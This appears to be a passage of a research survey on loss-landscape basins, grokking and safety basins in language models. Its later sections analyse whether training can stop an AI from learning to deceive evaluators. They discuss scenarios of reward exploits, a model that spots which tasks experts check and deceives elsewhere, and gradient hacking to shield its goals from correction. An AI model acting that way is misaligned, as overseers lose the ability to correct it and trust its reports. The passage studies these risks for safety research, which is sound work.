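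Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two solutions, even after allowing for symmetries, the solutions must use different mechanisms. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer. They also point out that solutions with different mechanisms can still be joined by such a line. For example, in the one-layer network $f = p\,x_{\text{object}} + q\,x_{\text{box}}$, every setting with $p+q=1$ fits the data, so a straight low-loss line joins the solution that uses only the object ($p=1, q=0$) to the one that uses only the box ($p=0, q=1$).

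### Fine-tuning often leaves the cue in place

Lubana and colleagues studied networks that had learned to classify photographs by the boxes in them. To remove this reliance, they trained the networks further on photographs without boxes, for 100 passes through the data. With a small or medium learning rate, a straight low-loss line usually still connected the retrained network to the original, and the retrained network still relied on boxes when they were added back. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared on the line and the network stopped relying on boxes. A barrier also appeared at small learning rates when every image in the original training had contained a box, because the network had learned nothing about objects and had to learn a new mechanism.

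The four-weight network suggests why gentle fine-tuning fails. Without a box, $x_{\text{box}}=0$, so the gradient with respect to the box-reading weights $a_2$ and $v$ is zero. Fine-tuning increases $a_1$ and $u$ until the network can read the object, but leaves $a_2$ and $v$ unchanged. When a box returns, it affects the output as much as the object does. This failure would occur without any barrier, because reading boxes doesn't increase the loss on the fine-tuning data.

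A more practical test allowed only 2,500 clean images for the repair. Of the other 47,500 training images, 60% to 90% had boxes, depending on the setting. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for the 60% setting. A low number is good in the last column, because the label there matches only the box and guessing would score 10%.

| Repair method | No box | Box in telltale position | Box in random position | Object swapped |
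|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

All five networks do reasonably well on clean photographs, but only the last one recognizes objects regardless of the box. A new network trained on only the 2,500 clean images reached 47.5% accuracy without boxes, so most of what the original network had learned about objects was worth keeping.

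Connectivity-based fine-tuning is the remedy that Lubana and colleagues designed. Its loss has three terms:

- The ordinary classification loss on the clean images.
- A barrier term. It picks a random point on the straight line back to the original network and pushes the loss there, on images with boxes, up towards 1.
- An invariance term, which pulls together the network's average internal representation of each class with and without boxes.

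The barrier term drives the network to a different mechanism, and the invariance term selects one that ignores the box. How much the barrier term contributes depends on the dataset. Dropping it on CIFAR-10 raised the accuracy on swapped objects only from 8.75% to 24.4%, so the other terms accounted for most of the reduction. On CIFAR-100, where the box's colour and position together encode the class, the same change raised it from 14.6% to 81.6%. Without the invariance term, some networks learned to avoid the class that the box indicated. Even the full method scored 46.0% on swapped objects when 90% of the CIFAR-100 images had boxes.

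Experiments by Lubana and colleagues cast doubt on their suggestion that training may have to surmount a loss barrier when the old and new mechanisms differ in complexity. Their curved paths go around the barrier, and their remedy uses ordinary gradient descent on a different loss to reach a network on the other side of a barrier. A barrier on the straight line between two networks seems to indicate that the mechanism has changed rather than to obstruct the change.

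### How general the curved paths are

Lubana and colleagues also state a theorem that, with enough parameters, some continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions, whatever mechanisms they use. The proof relies on an earlier result that one neuron per layer beyond the minimum is enough. In the comments on a forum post, *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, a reader pointed out that the earlier result assumes the smallest network able to fit the data has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons. That assumption rules out solutions with different mechanisms, which the theorem is meant to cover.

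The proof also cites Nguyen's 2019 theorem, which doesn't make that assumption. By the same reader's account, this theorem requires a layer with two hidden neurons per training example, or 100,000 neurons for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Nguyen's later theorem roughly halves the required width, but language-model pretraining is still far from meeting it. For networks of ordinary width, the claim that different mechanisms are connected therefore depends on the paths researchers have found.

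### The same data, different generalization

The two kinds of network in these experiments saw different data. Training can also be path dependent, meaning that details such as the random seed determine which mechanism a network learns. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They compared 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

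The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, so Juneja and colleagues compared them on sentence pairs for which shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" contains the main words of "The dog scared the cat" but doesn't follow from it. A classifier that only looks for shared words wrongly predicts that it does.

They then measured the barriers on the straight lines between copies, recording the highest barrier on any stretch of each line. The copies fell into two clusters, with low barriers inside each and higher ones between them. On sentence pairs where matching words gives the wrong answer, the 12 copies in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% accuracy, against 30.1% in the larger cluster. On ordinary sentences the averages were 83.9% and 84.4%. The larger cluster seemed to use some grammar, though not reliably, while the smaller one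 treated sentences more like bags of words.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Classifiers that detect duplicate questions again formed two clusters, but the clusters' average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) on questions with reordered words were close, at 0.436 and 0.424. On a test of grammaticality, one copy out of 48 was separate from the rest and generalized better than all of them, but this is only a single network.

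Juneja and colleagues also followed the question classifiers during fine-tuning. Those near the boundary between clusters sometimes drifted into the larger one, while those deep inside a cluster moved further in. They conclude that the clusters are distinct local minima that trap training runs.

Their appendix supports a weaker conclusion. It reports that curved paths of nearly constant loss between the two clusters of sentence classifiers were easy to find, so high barriers do not enclose those clusters. The learning rate also fell steadily after a short warm-up, which would make any copy settle close to where it already was. Both facts are consistent with a level landscape in which chance events early in training determine the mechanism and later training does little to change it. Networks along the curved paths often did worse on the tricky sentences than the better of the two endpoint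 networks, so the low-loss region around the good solutions also contains many poor ones.

Whether fine-tuned networks form clusters depends heavily on their starting point. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, and its fine-tuned copies showed no clear clusters and handled the tricky sentences much better. But the barriers between them were about as high as those between BERT's copies, so a barrier on a straight line doesn't always come with a recognizable difference in behaviour. For BERT, training the final layer alone before the rest of the network also removed most of the clustering. Each run then started its main phase from nearly the same place.

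Later work supports the link between straight-line paths and mechanisms more than the idea that barriers trap gradient descent. Lubana and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year later with image networks, using planted cues instead of differences that arose by chance in training. Symmetries are an unlikely explanation for the barriers Juneja and colleagues found, since all their networks were copies of one pretrained model. They tested only reordering the neurons, and found that the neurons already matched. Newer alignment methods for transformers could also be used to check the clusters.

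### Grokking, or changing mechanism during training

These comparisons all involve finished networks, but in grokking, a single network replaces its mechanism while it trains. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly and almost none of the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

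Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm it had learned by then. The network turns each number into an angle, combines the angles with trigonometric identities, and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score built from terms of the form

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\Big).$$

Every such term is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The network uses five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One alone would not be enough, because with $k=14$ an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. Adding the five terms with equal weight gives a score of 5 for the correct answer and about 1.4 for that wrong one. Removing these five frequencies from the network's output reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else improved it slightly.

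This algorithm is one of at least two that transformers learn for modular addition. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work that named them "Clock" and "Pizza". Modular addition is therefore another case in which networks can learn different mechanisms from the same dataset.

Knowing the final algorithm let Nanda and colleagues look for traces of it earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the general algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are missing, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. They also tracked the sum of the squared weights. Training went through three phases:

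- **Memorization**, up to about pass 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fell together, which means the network was fitting the data without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, from about 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss stayed flat. Excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall, and the weights shrank.
- **Cleanup**, from about 9,400 to 14,000. Test loss dropped suddenly and the weights shrank sharply as the network shed what it had memorized.

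Test accuracy jumps late because the memorized answers at first outweigh the general ones on unseen pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical groups, places the jump at the point where the general algorithm can compete with the noise from memorization.

### What weight decay does

Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or some other form of regularization, it did not happen.

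Suppose one part of a network memorizes and another computes the general rule. Each part is a product of two equal weights, of size $m$ for the memorizing part and $g$ for the general part, and the general part produces $s$ times as much output from weights of the same size. Let $r = 1 - sg^2 - m^2$ be the remaining error on the training data and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. Gradient flow then gives

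$$\frac{dm}{dt} = (r-\lambda)\,m, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = (s\,r-\lambda)\,g.$$

Once the network has memorized the data, $m$ stops changing, so $r=\lambda$. If the general part is more efficient than memorizing ($s>1$), it then grows exponentially at the rate $(s-1)\lambda$, which is proportional to the weight decay. As it grows, it reduces the error, and the memorizing part starts to shrink.

With $s=2$, $\lambda=0.01$ and a general part that starts at $g=0.001$, the general part supplies 1% of the output after about 430 units of time and half of it after about 690. On unseen inputs the memorizing part amounts to a random guess between $+1$ and $-1$, so accuracy stays at chance until the general part outweighs it and then jumps to 100%. The training error $r$ falls gently from 0.01 to 0.005 over the whole transition. Everything takes about ten times as long with a tenth of the weight decay,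 and $g$ never grows if there is no weight decay.

In this model, the memorized solution ($g=0$) is a strict saddle whose downward curvature is proportional to the weight decay, so no barrier surrounds it. Training can still appear to have stopped there when weight decay is weak, because the descent direction is then almost flat.

This is a simple version of the usual account of grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, attributes grokking to competition between a memorizing circuit and a general one that differ in efficiency under weight decay. That account correctly predicted ungrokking, in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when training continues on a smaller dataset. The small model does the same, because memorizing a few examples takes little weight, so $s$ drops below 1 and the general part shrinks.

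### How much grokking shows about barriers

Nanda and colleagues' network changed from memorizing to using the general algorithm while its training loss stayed flat, so it crossed no sizeable barrier. Noise from small batches played no part, because every step used the full training set. The absence of this noise is hard to reconcile with the idea, which Nanda and colleagues mention, that grokking is a random walk among solutions that fit the data. It also means the noise-driven escape described earlier can't explain every case of grokking, though noise may matter in other setups.

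The experiment doesn't prove that gradient flow would follow the same route. The optimizer was AdamW, whose steps are finite and carry momentum, so it could have stepped over small ridges that don't show up in a plot. Nanda and colleagues also cite work that attributes some grokking to an instability in optimizers of this kind. Under weight decay, training would never have settled at the memorized solution, so the network had no trap to escape, and the experiment doesn't show how a network would get out of one.

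The network also has about 227,000 parameters, or nearly 60 for each training example, a far higher ratio than in language model pretraining. When Nanda and colleagues used more data, training and test loss fell together, with no delay. Their networks were small, and each learned a single task with one compact solution.

A stronger conclusion, from the forum post, is that both algorithms grow from roughly the start of training, and that the basin in a plot of the loss reflects only the algorithm that currently dominates the output. The published measures support the second claim better than the first, because the network did not yet use the key frequencies in the first 1,400 passes, and circuit formation began only after it had memorized the training pairs.

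One commenter on the post rejects the idea of two algorithms in one basin. The commenter argues that a network that is half memorizer and half general implements a third algorithm, and that each new piece of circuitry moves the network into a different basin. Much of this disagreement is over what to call a basin. The commenter still describes training as passing through dozens of basins, along connected regions of zero loss, on its way to the general solution. If that is right, high barriers between those basins are unlikely.

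### Basins around large language models

Nobody can reverse-engineer a large language model's algorithm as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. Researchers have instead moved the weights of trained models in different directions and measured what changes. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, measuring how often each refused harmful requests. When the weights moved in random directions, the refusal rate held steady up to a certain distance and then collapsed abruptly. The paper calls the steady region a safety basin.

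Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding. For one 7-billion-parameter model, a statistical test gave 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave its safety score unchanged when the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. Larger models had wider basins, and in a model with half a billion parameters the scores changed smoothly instead. Peng and colleagues instead found that abilities other than refusal declined gradually as the weights moved away from the original model. The two groups used different models and questions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

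Chen and colleagues then searched for the worst direction. Along it, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they tested, in all the models.

Both findings make sense in a space with billions of dimensions, where a model's loss can be almost unaffected by random changes to its parameters but extremely sensitive to a few chosen ones. Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters and its loss curves upward, with curvature 1, in only 1,000 perpendicular directions. A step of length $d$ in one of those directions raises the loss by $d^2/2$. A random step of the same length is spread over all 7 billion dimensions, so on average it raises the loss by only one seven-millionth as much. It would have to be about 2,600 times as long to raise the loss by the same amount.

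Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for arbitrary changes. If a model's average score is $p$ when each weight receives random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then after any move of length $d$ the average score is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They give $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.003$ as an example. With 7 billion parameters, noise of that size moves the weights a total distance of about 250. For a move in an arbitrary direction, the guaranteed score drops to 0.5 after a distance of only 0.004. The bound describes the worst case, and most training does far less harm per step, but the gap shows how little a wide basin promises about a direction that an optimizer has chosen.

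These basins also differ from those in the rest of this literature because they are regions where a benchmark score stays constant, and the score counts each answer as either right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues plotted the probability that the model gives to correct text, which is much closer to what training optimizes, the surface was smooth, with no flat floor or sudden edge. They argue that the flat floor is more than a rounding effect, since the wording of answers often changes inside a basin while the answers stay correct. Even so, the training loss need not rise at the edge of such a basin.

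Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in directions that fall between random and worst-case ones. Chen and colleagues found that the direction from one model to its developer's own later version behaved much like a random one. Training on data unlike the original training data gave a narrower basin. Along one harmful direction, refusals collapsed early while scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed intact, so a single behaviour can change with little effect on other test scores.

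Peng and colleagues tracked models through fine-tuning on harmful examples. Each pass moved the models further from their starting point, and ordinary gradient descent was enough to take them out of the safety basin. When the training data also included examples of safe behaviour, the models stayed inside.

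## Whether a valley separates intended behaviour from an exploit

Fine-tuning on harmful examples rewards harmful answers at every step, so ordinary gradient descent can move a model out of its safety basin. But if an exploit takes skill, a clumsy attempt may score worse than no attempt. The reward would then have a valley between intended behaviour and the exploit, which is equivalent to a ridge in the loss.

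### The half-competent manipulator

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra considers what would happen if developers trained a powerful model on a wide range of tasks with human feedback. Cotra expects the model to play the training game, which means doing whatever scores best, including deceiving its evaluators when deception scores better than honest work.

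One reader replied on a forum that gradient descent might never find a policy of skilled manipulation. Descent changes a network gradually, and the network's capabilities, as benchmarks measure them, vary more or less continuously with its weights. So before training produces a skilled manipulator, it must produce a poor one that fools careless evaluators but not careful ones. If developers penalize clumsy manipulation heavily enough, the poor manipulator gets less reward than a model that never manipulates, and descent does not pass through it. The reader suggested several ways to make the penalty reliable, including honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) and highly skilled supervisors on randomly chosen tasks, but conceded that almost nobody was doing this. The reader also thought that a continuous path to a straightforwardly helpful model probably exists, though it might be very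 hard to find.

An older, related idea starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning of a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once nobody can stop it. Stuart Armstrong and a co-author recount an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a system with limited resources would find human values easier to learn than to fake, because lies soon become complicated to maintain. They develop this into the "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad values reveals them before it can deceive anyone. That version depends on people noticing the stumble and responding, whereas the forum version requires only a low reward.

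In the forum argument, the reader compared the poor manipulator with a random model. A better comparison is with a network that is otherwise the same but doesn't manipulate, because a network that has learned anything about manipulation has probably learned a good deal else and scores far above a random one. Even compared with that network, an update that adds clumsy manipulation can raise the reward, because one update can change several things at once. If better ordinary work raises the reward by 3 points and clumsy manipulation lowers it by 2, the reward still rises.

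### A model with attempts and skill

Let $p$ be the chance that the network attempts the exploit on a given task, and let $c$ be its skill, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Compared with honest work, success gains $G$ and failure loses $L$. The average reward, counted from the level of honest work, is

$$J = p\,\big(cG - (1-c)L\big),$$

so attempts pay only when $c > L/(G+L)$. If a failure costs nine times what a success gains, the threshold is 0.9. With $G=1$ and $L=9$, the formula becomes $J = p(10c-9)$.

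A network that goes from $p=c=0$ to $p=c=1$ gains 1 in reward. On the straight line between these points, where both quantities equal $s$, the reward is $10s^2-9s$. It falls to about −2 at $s=0.45$ and returns to zero only at $s=0.9$. If a single parameter controlled both quantities, the forum argument would be correct and this would be a trap, because gradient ascent from any $s$ below 0.45 would lead back to $s=0$.

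If $p$ and $c$ can change separately, there is a path around the valley. Raising $c$ from 0 to 1 while $p$ stays at zero leaves the reward unchanged, and then raising $p$ increases the reward to 1. If $p$ is slightly above zero, the reward also rises during the first stage, because the slope of $J$ along $c$ is $10p$. The valley lies only across the direct route, as do most of the ridges between separately trained networks.

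Gradient ascent does not directly follow the detour, though. At $p=0.01$ and $c=0.1$, the slope is 0.1 along $c$ and −8 along $p$, so training mostly makes the network attempt the exploit less often. As attempts become rarer, the slope along $c$ shrinks, and the network improves at the exploit more slowly.

To find out how this ends, suppose that $p$ and $c$ each have their own logit, as in the reinforcement learning examples. Gradient flow then gives

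$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2(10c-9), \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = 10\,p\,c^2(1-c)^2.$$

Skill keeps rising as long as $p$ is above zero, so there is no critical point where the policy could settle permanently. Eventually $c$ passes 0.9 and $p$ starts to recover. The time this takes depends very strongly on the initial skill. In the table, $p$ always starts at 0.01.

| Skill at the start | Lowest chance of an attempt | Time until the network attempts the exploit half the time |
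|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 (it never falls) | about 160 |
| 0.5 | 0.0018 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000025 | about 12 million |

In this model, the valley only delays the exploit, but the longest delay would exceed any realistic training run. The figures assume exact gradients. With a method that learns from samples, one in 4 million outputs would attempt the exploit at the lowest point in the last row, and the method would get no signal about the exploit for most of the run.

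### Skill that grows for honest reasons

A second reader described how a model could become a skilled manipulator without first being a clumsy one. Training teaches it about human psychology, its own situation and persuasion, because these help with honest tasks such as correcting people's misunderstandings of science. While planning, it occasionally considers deception but rejects it, correctly judging that it would probably get caught. Once it is more skilled, it judges the risk to be low, deceives its evaluators and gets the reward.

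A small payoff for skill on honest tasks is enough to produce this in the model. Suppose that payoff is $0.1c$, a tenth of what the perfected exploit would add. Starting from $p=0.01$ and $c=0.1$, skill passes 0.9 after about 220 units of time, while $p$ is still around 0.001. The exploit takes over after about 1,400 units, compared with 12 million without the payoff.

In the second reader's scenario, the model chooses when to attempt the exploit. If it does so only when its skill $c$ exceeds 0.9, its reward never falls below that of honest work, and the valley disappears entirely. This requires an accurate estimate of its own skill. A model that overestimates its skill by 0.1 starts attempting the exploit at $c=0.8$, where each attempt earns 1 point less on average than honest work. Training would discourage these attempts, but much less than hopeless ones, which earn 9 points less.

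The second reader was unsure whether the model would be trying to get reward, as the scenario assumes. The reader also saw an opportunity for developers in the middle stage, when the model rejects deception only because it is too risky. Penalizing failed attempts would have no effect at that stage because the model makes no attempts, so developers would have to detect the reasoning itself.

### How steep the slope can be

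Another objection in the exchange was that continuity guarantees very little. A continuous function can still rise so steeply that it looks like a cliff from a distance, as an essay on *continuity assumptions* illustrates. Lipschitz continuity, which limits the slope, is a stronger condition. If skill changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in parameter space, and each update moves the parameters by at most $\delta$, then raising skill from 0.1 to 0.9 takes at least $0.8/(K\delta)$ updates. With $\delta = 0.001$, the minimum is 800 updates if $K=1$, but only one if $K=800$.

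The objector expected large slopes in models with memory, which do much of their learning during a task, without gradient descent. A small change in the weights could then greatly change what the model learns during the task. The first reader agreed that nobody should rely entirely on the continuity assumption, but would still be very surprised if one gradient step produced a large jump in capability, and wanted to see experiments.

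Steepness doesn't by itself get gradient descent across the valley, because on the near side the gradient still pushes the weights back towards the intended behaviour. Steepness helps only if something else is also moving the weights, such as noise, momentum or progress on other tasks. A steep slope makes the valley narrow, so a single update might then carry the weights across it.

### What descent can be expected to miss

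Cotra puts the burden of proof on those who expect training to miss the policy with the higher reward. The *Appendices* to the essay argue that this expectation amounts to knowing a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short, so people who hold it should be able to predict its failures. For example, they could show that a pretrained model recognizes the colour red, then correctly predict that a training procedure that rewards it for approaching red objects will lead it to approach purple ones instead. Cotra would want many such successes in different domains, and thinks most people, including optimists, would expect them to be very hard to produce.

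Shang and colleagues have passed a milder version of this test. Rewarding partial success sometimes kept their language model from learning the highest-scoring behaviour, as their theory implies. But the obstacle was that the model seldom produced that behaviour at the start, whereas Cotra asks about a capability that the model plainly has. The half-competent manipulator argument is also a specific prediction of failure, but in the model above it holds indefinitely only if attempts and skill have to grow together.

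Mikhail Samin doubts that a valley would help for a different reason. In *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, Samin takes the grokking experiments as a sign that gradient descent can be building a distant, better algorithm from the start of training, as if it were going down two basins at once.

If that is how training generally works, designers gain little by widening the basin around a well-behaved algorithm. Training might slowly build a misaligned algorithm with a lower loss in the same network, and researchers inspecting the network might mistake the early stages of that algorithm for noise. Samin presents this as speculation and is unsure whether it applies to language models, which have far fewer parameters relative to their data.

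The two-basin picture also requires that the unfinished algorithm not hurt performance. The half-built rule for modular addition didn't visibly raise the training loss, but a half-built manipulator loses 8 points per attempt at $c=0.1$. The gradient there increases skill, which is part of the exploit, but discourages using that skill. Samin's concern therefore applies best to exploits whose parts are harmless or useful on their own.

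In *kh's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer kh guesses that if no descending channel leads to a structure of this kind that depends on $k$ parameters, training has to get all of them right at once. The region of starting points from which training reaches the structure would then be exponentially smaller than if a channel involving half the parameters led there. A series of channels that add a few parameters at a time would enlarge the region further. kh suspects that in practice training builds only things it can assemble one very small piece at a time. Such things resemble the staircase targets that networks learn quickly. If kh is right, a high reward for the finished exploit matters less than whether its pieces are rewarded along the way.

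### Whether early training leaves a lasting mark

A valley that preserves a network's intended behaviour early in training is of little use if later training restructures the network anyway. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger describe the implications of high and low path dependence, which is sensitivity to the details of training.

If path dependence is high, the circuits that form early tend to survive. The result of an honesty check halfway through training would then probably still hold at the end, and a small intervention early on could have lasting effects. In one version of this picture, trained models fall into a few stable clusters separated by ridges. If a network is nudged slightly towards another cluster, further training undoes the change, but if it is pushed over the ridge, it stays on the other side. Designers would like honest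 behaviour to be surrounded by such a ridge. But two laboratories with slightly different procedures could get very different models, so they might have to copy a safe procedure exactly.

If path dependence is low, different runs end up in similar places, and efficient new circuits often replace clumsy old ones late in training, so a property that had seemed stable can disappear. One reason Hebbar and Hubinger give for expecting this is the first view in this report, that high-dimensional spaces always contain plenty of low-loss paths. Early checks would then be less informative, although results would vary less between laboratories.

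Hebbar and Hubinger remain mostly agnostic about which is true. They suspect that the signs of path dependence tend to occur together, but say they have no proof. A commenter on their post thought the answer would differ between training procedures, in which case developers could choose a procedure partly based on how path-dependent it is.

The answer can also depend on when training stops. In the model with attempts and skill, a network that starts with a skill of 0.5 and $p=0.01$ uses the exploit after 10,000 units of time, while one that starts with a skill of 0.1 and the same $p$ practically never does. After 20 million units both use it, so the outcome looks strongly path-dependent if training stops at 10,000.

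### Whether a model could raise its own ridge

In the forum argument, the developers' penalties create the ridge. Some researchers have asked whether a model could create one itself to keep training from changing its goals. They call this gradient hacking. In the intuitive version, one part of the network monitors the rest and makes the output worse whenever the goals start to change, so any such change raises the loss.

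*Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* points out a confusion in this picture. When the training data are fixed, the loss is a fixed function of all the parameters. Changing the weights moves the network to a different point in the landscape but can't alter the landscape's shape. The monitoring part can shape only a slice of the landscape, which is the loss as a function of the other parameters while its own are held fixed. But gradient descent updates the monitoring part's parameters too.

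A loss with two parameters shows what this can lead to. Suppose training would move a goal-related parameter $z$ from 0 to 1, and a tripwire of strength $e$ adds loss when $z$ moves:

$$\tfrac12(1-z)^2 + \tfrac12e^2z^2.$$

If $e$ stayed at 10, the lowest loss would be at $z\approx0.01$, and training would barely change the goal. But the slope along $e$ is $ez^2$, so training gradually weakens the tripwire. As it weakens, $z$ increases, which makes the tripwire weaken faster. The only critical point is at $z=1$, $e=0$, where the tripwire is gone and training has changed the goal. Under gradient flow, $z$ takes about 2,600 units of time to reach one half if $e$ starts at 10, and about 25 million if $e$ starts at 100. The tripwire eventually fails, but it could easily last longer than a training run.

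Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) makes a general argument along these lines for supervised learning. Gradient descent updates every parameter at once, so the part of the network doing the hacking can't shield its own circuitry or its connections to the rest. Descent keeps no record of past losses, so it can't trade a higher loss now for a lower one later. It also depends only on the local slope, so a steep cliff nearby has no effect on it. The author tried to build toy gradient hackers by hand and failed, but acknowledges that this might reflect a lack of ingenuity.

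Real training departs from this ideal in ways that might let a gradient hacker survive. Developers usually cap the size of the gradient. They also average it over a batch of examples, which might let opposing effects cancel. Some architectures have components that no gradient passes through. Conjecture adds that a gradient hacker could survive for an entire run in a very flat region, and that better optimizers would prevent this. Developers could watch for most of these weaknesses without understanding the network's internals, though cancellation within a batch would be hard to spot.

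A gradient hacker could also sit at a bad local minimum. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes a hypothetical network that behaves perfectly 99% of the time and dangerously the other 1%, with a loss of 0.1, while another minimum has a loss of zero. The essay calls this unlikely in practice, partly because local minima should be rare in high dimensions. That reason relies on the counting argument, which is much weaker for real networks than for random functions. Even a global minimum may not be safe. A network that misbehaves only on an input that never occurs in training has the same training loss as one that never misbehaves, so gradient descent has no slope to follow to remove the flaw.

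Both essays treat reinforcement learning as an exception, because the model's outputs help determine what it trains on. A model that understood this could avoid trying the behaviour that training would reinforce. In the mathematical model with attempts and skill, this means holding $p$ at exactly zero, where training changes neither quantity. The same tactic could protect good goals from an exploit or bad goals from correction. But a model that can foresee such an update can presumably also foresee the higher reward, and will pursue it if it plans to maximize reward.

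### The cruxes

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the skills an exploit requires are useful for other tasks. Persuasion, programming and knowing what evaluators like obviously are. Cotra's more extreme examples, such as editing the records that evaluators see, rely mostly on general computing ability. Some exploits have no honest use, such as answering a question with a single bracket that the grader happens to accept, but these take hardly any skill. A valley would last only if the exploit were difficult and the difficult part were useless for everything else, and it is not easy to think of realistic examples.

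The valley also depends on developers reliably penalizing failure. If a failed attempt loses 9 points only one time in ten, and otherwise loses nothing, the skill needed to make attempts worthwhile drops from 0.9 to about 0.47. If developers catch only one failure in a hundred, it drops to about 0.08. Many training setups have no special penalty and give 1 point for an accepted answer and 0 for anything else. If honest answers succeed with probability $h$, a successful exploit gains $1-h$ over the average honest score and a failed one loses $h$, so the threshold is $h$. On a problem that the model solves honestly 90% of the time, the exploit must work more than 90% of the time to be worthwhile, while on a problem that it solves 5% of the time, an exploit that works 6% of the time is enough. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits spread only on hard problems.

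Careful review can remove the incentive to use the exploit. Suppose infallible experts check a random 20% of tasks. A model that attempts the exploit on every task can't succeed more than 80% of the time, so with $L=9G$ the attempts lower its expected reward, however skilled it becomes. Cotra expects a capable model to look for cues about who is checking. If it recognized three quarters of the expert-checked tasks and behaved honestly on those, its attempts on the remaining tasks could succeed 94% of the time, enough to raise its expected reward. Real experts also have blind spots. Cotra grants that staged opportunities to misbehave would make a model more cautious, even about some violations it could have got away with, but thinks it would still pursue reward, using a different strategy.

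Reward has no effect on an exploit that never occurs, so it also matters whether the exploit still has some chance of occurring. Penalties lower that chance, while earlier training on text that describes the exploit can raise it. Cotra argues that even a single exploratory attempt reinforces whatever led to it, and that penalising the exploit once it is discovered may not undo this. In the model with attempts and skill, a penalty of nine times the gain outweighs the occasional success while skill is below 0.9, but only if the penalty is applied. Counting attempts can also give false reassurance, because a model that considers the exploit each time and rejects it as too risky has the same $p$ as one that never thinks of it. A small change in the first model's estimate of the risk could lead it to use the exploit regularly.

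*Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* notes that developers don't usually train large models until the loss stops improving, because that uses computing power inefficiently. A run may therefore end before the model finds an exploit, or before training has removed one. In the model with attempts and skill, starting from $p=0.01$, a run of 10,000 units ends with the network using the exploit if its initial skill is above about 0.31. This threshold falls to about 0.19 for a run ten times as long, and about 0.13 for one a hundred times as long. A valley that kept one model from learning an exploit might not stop its successor, which is likely to start with more skill and may train for longer.
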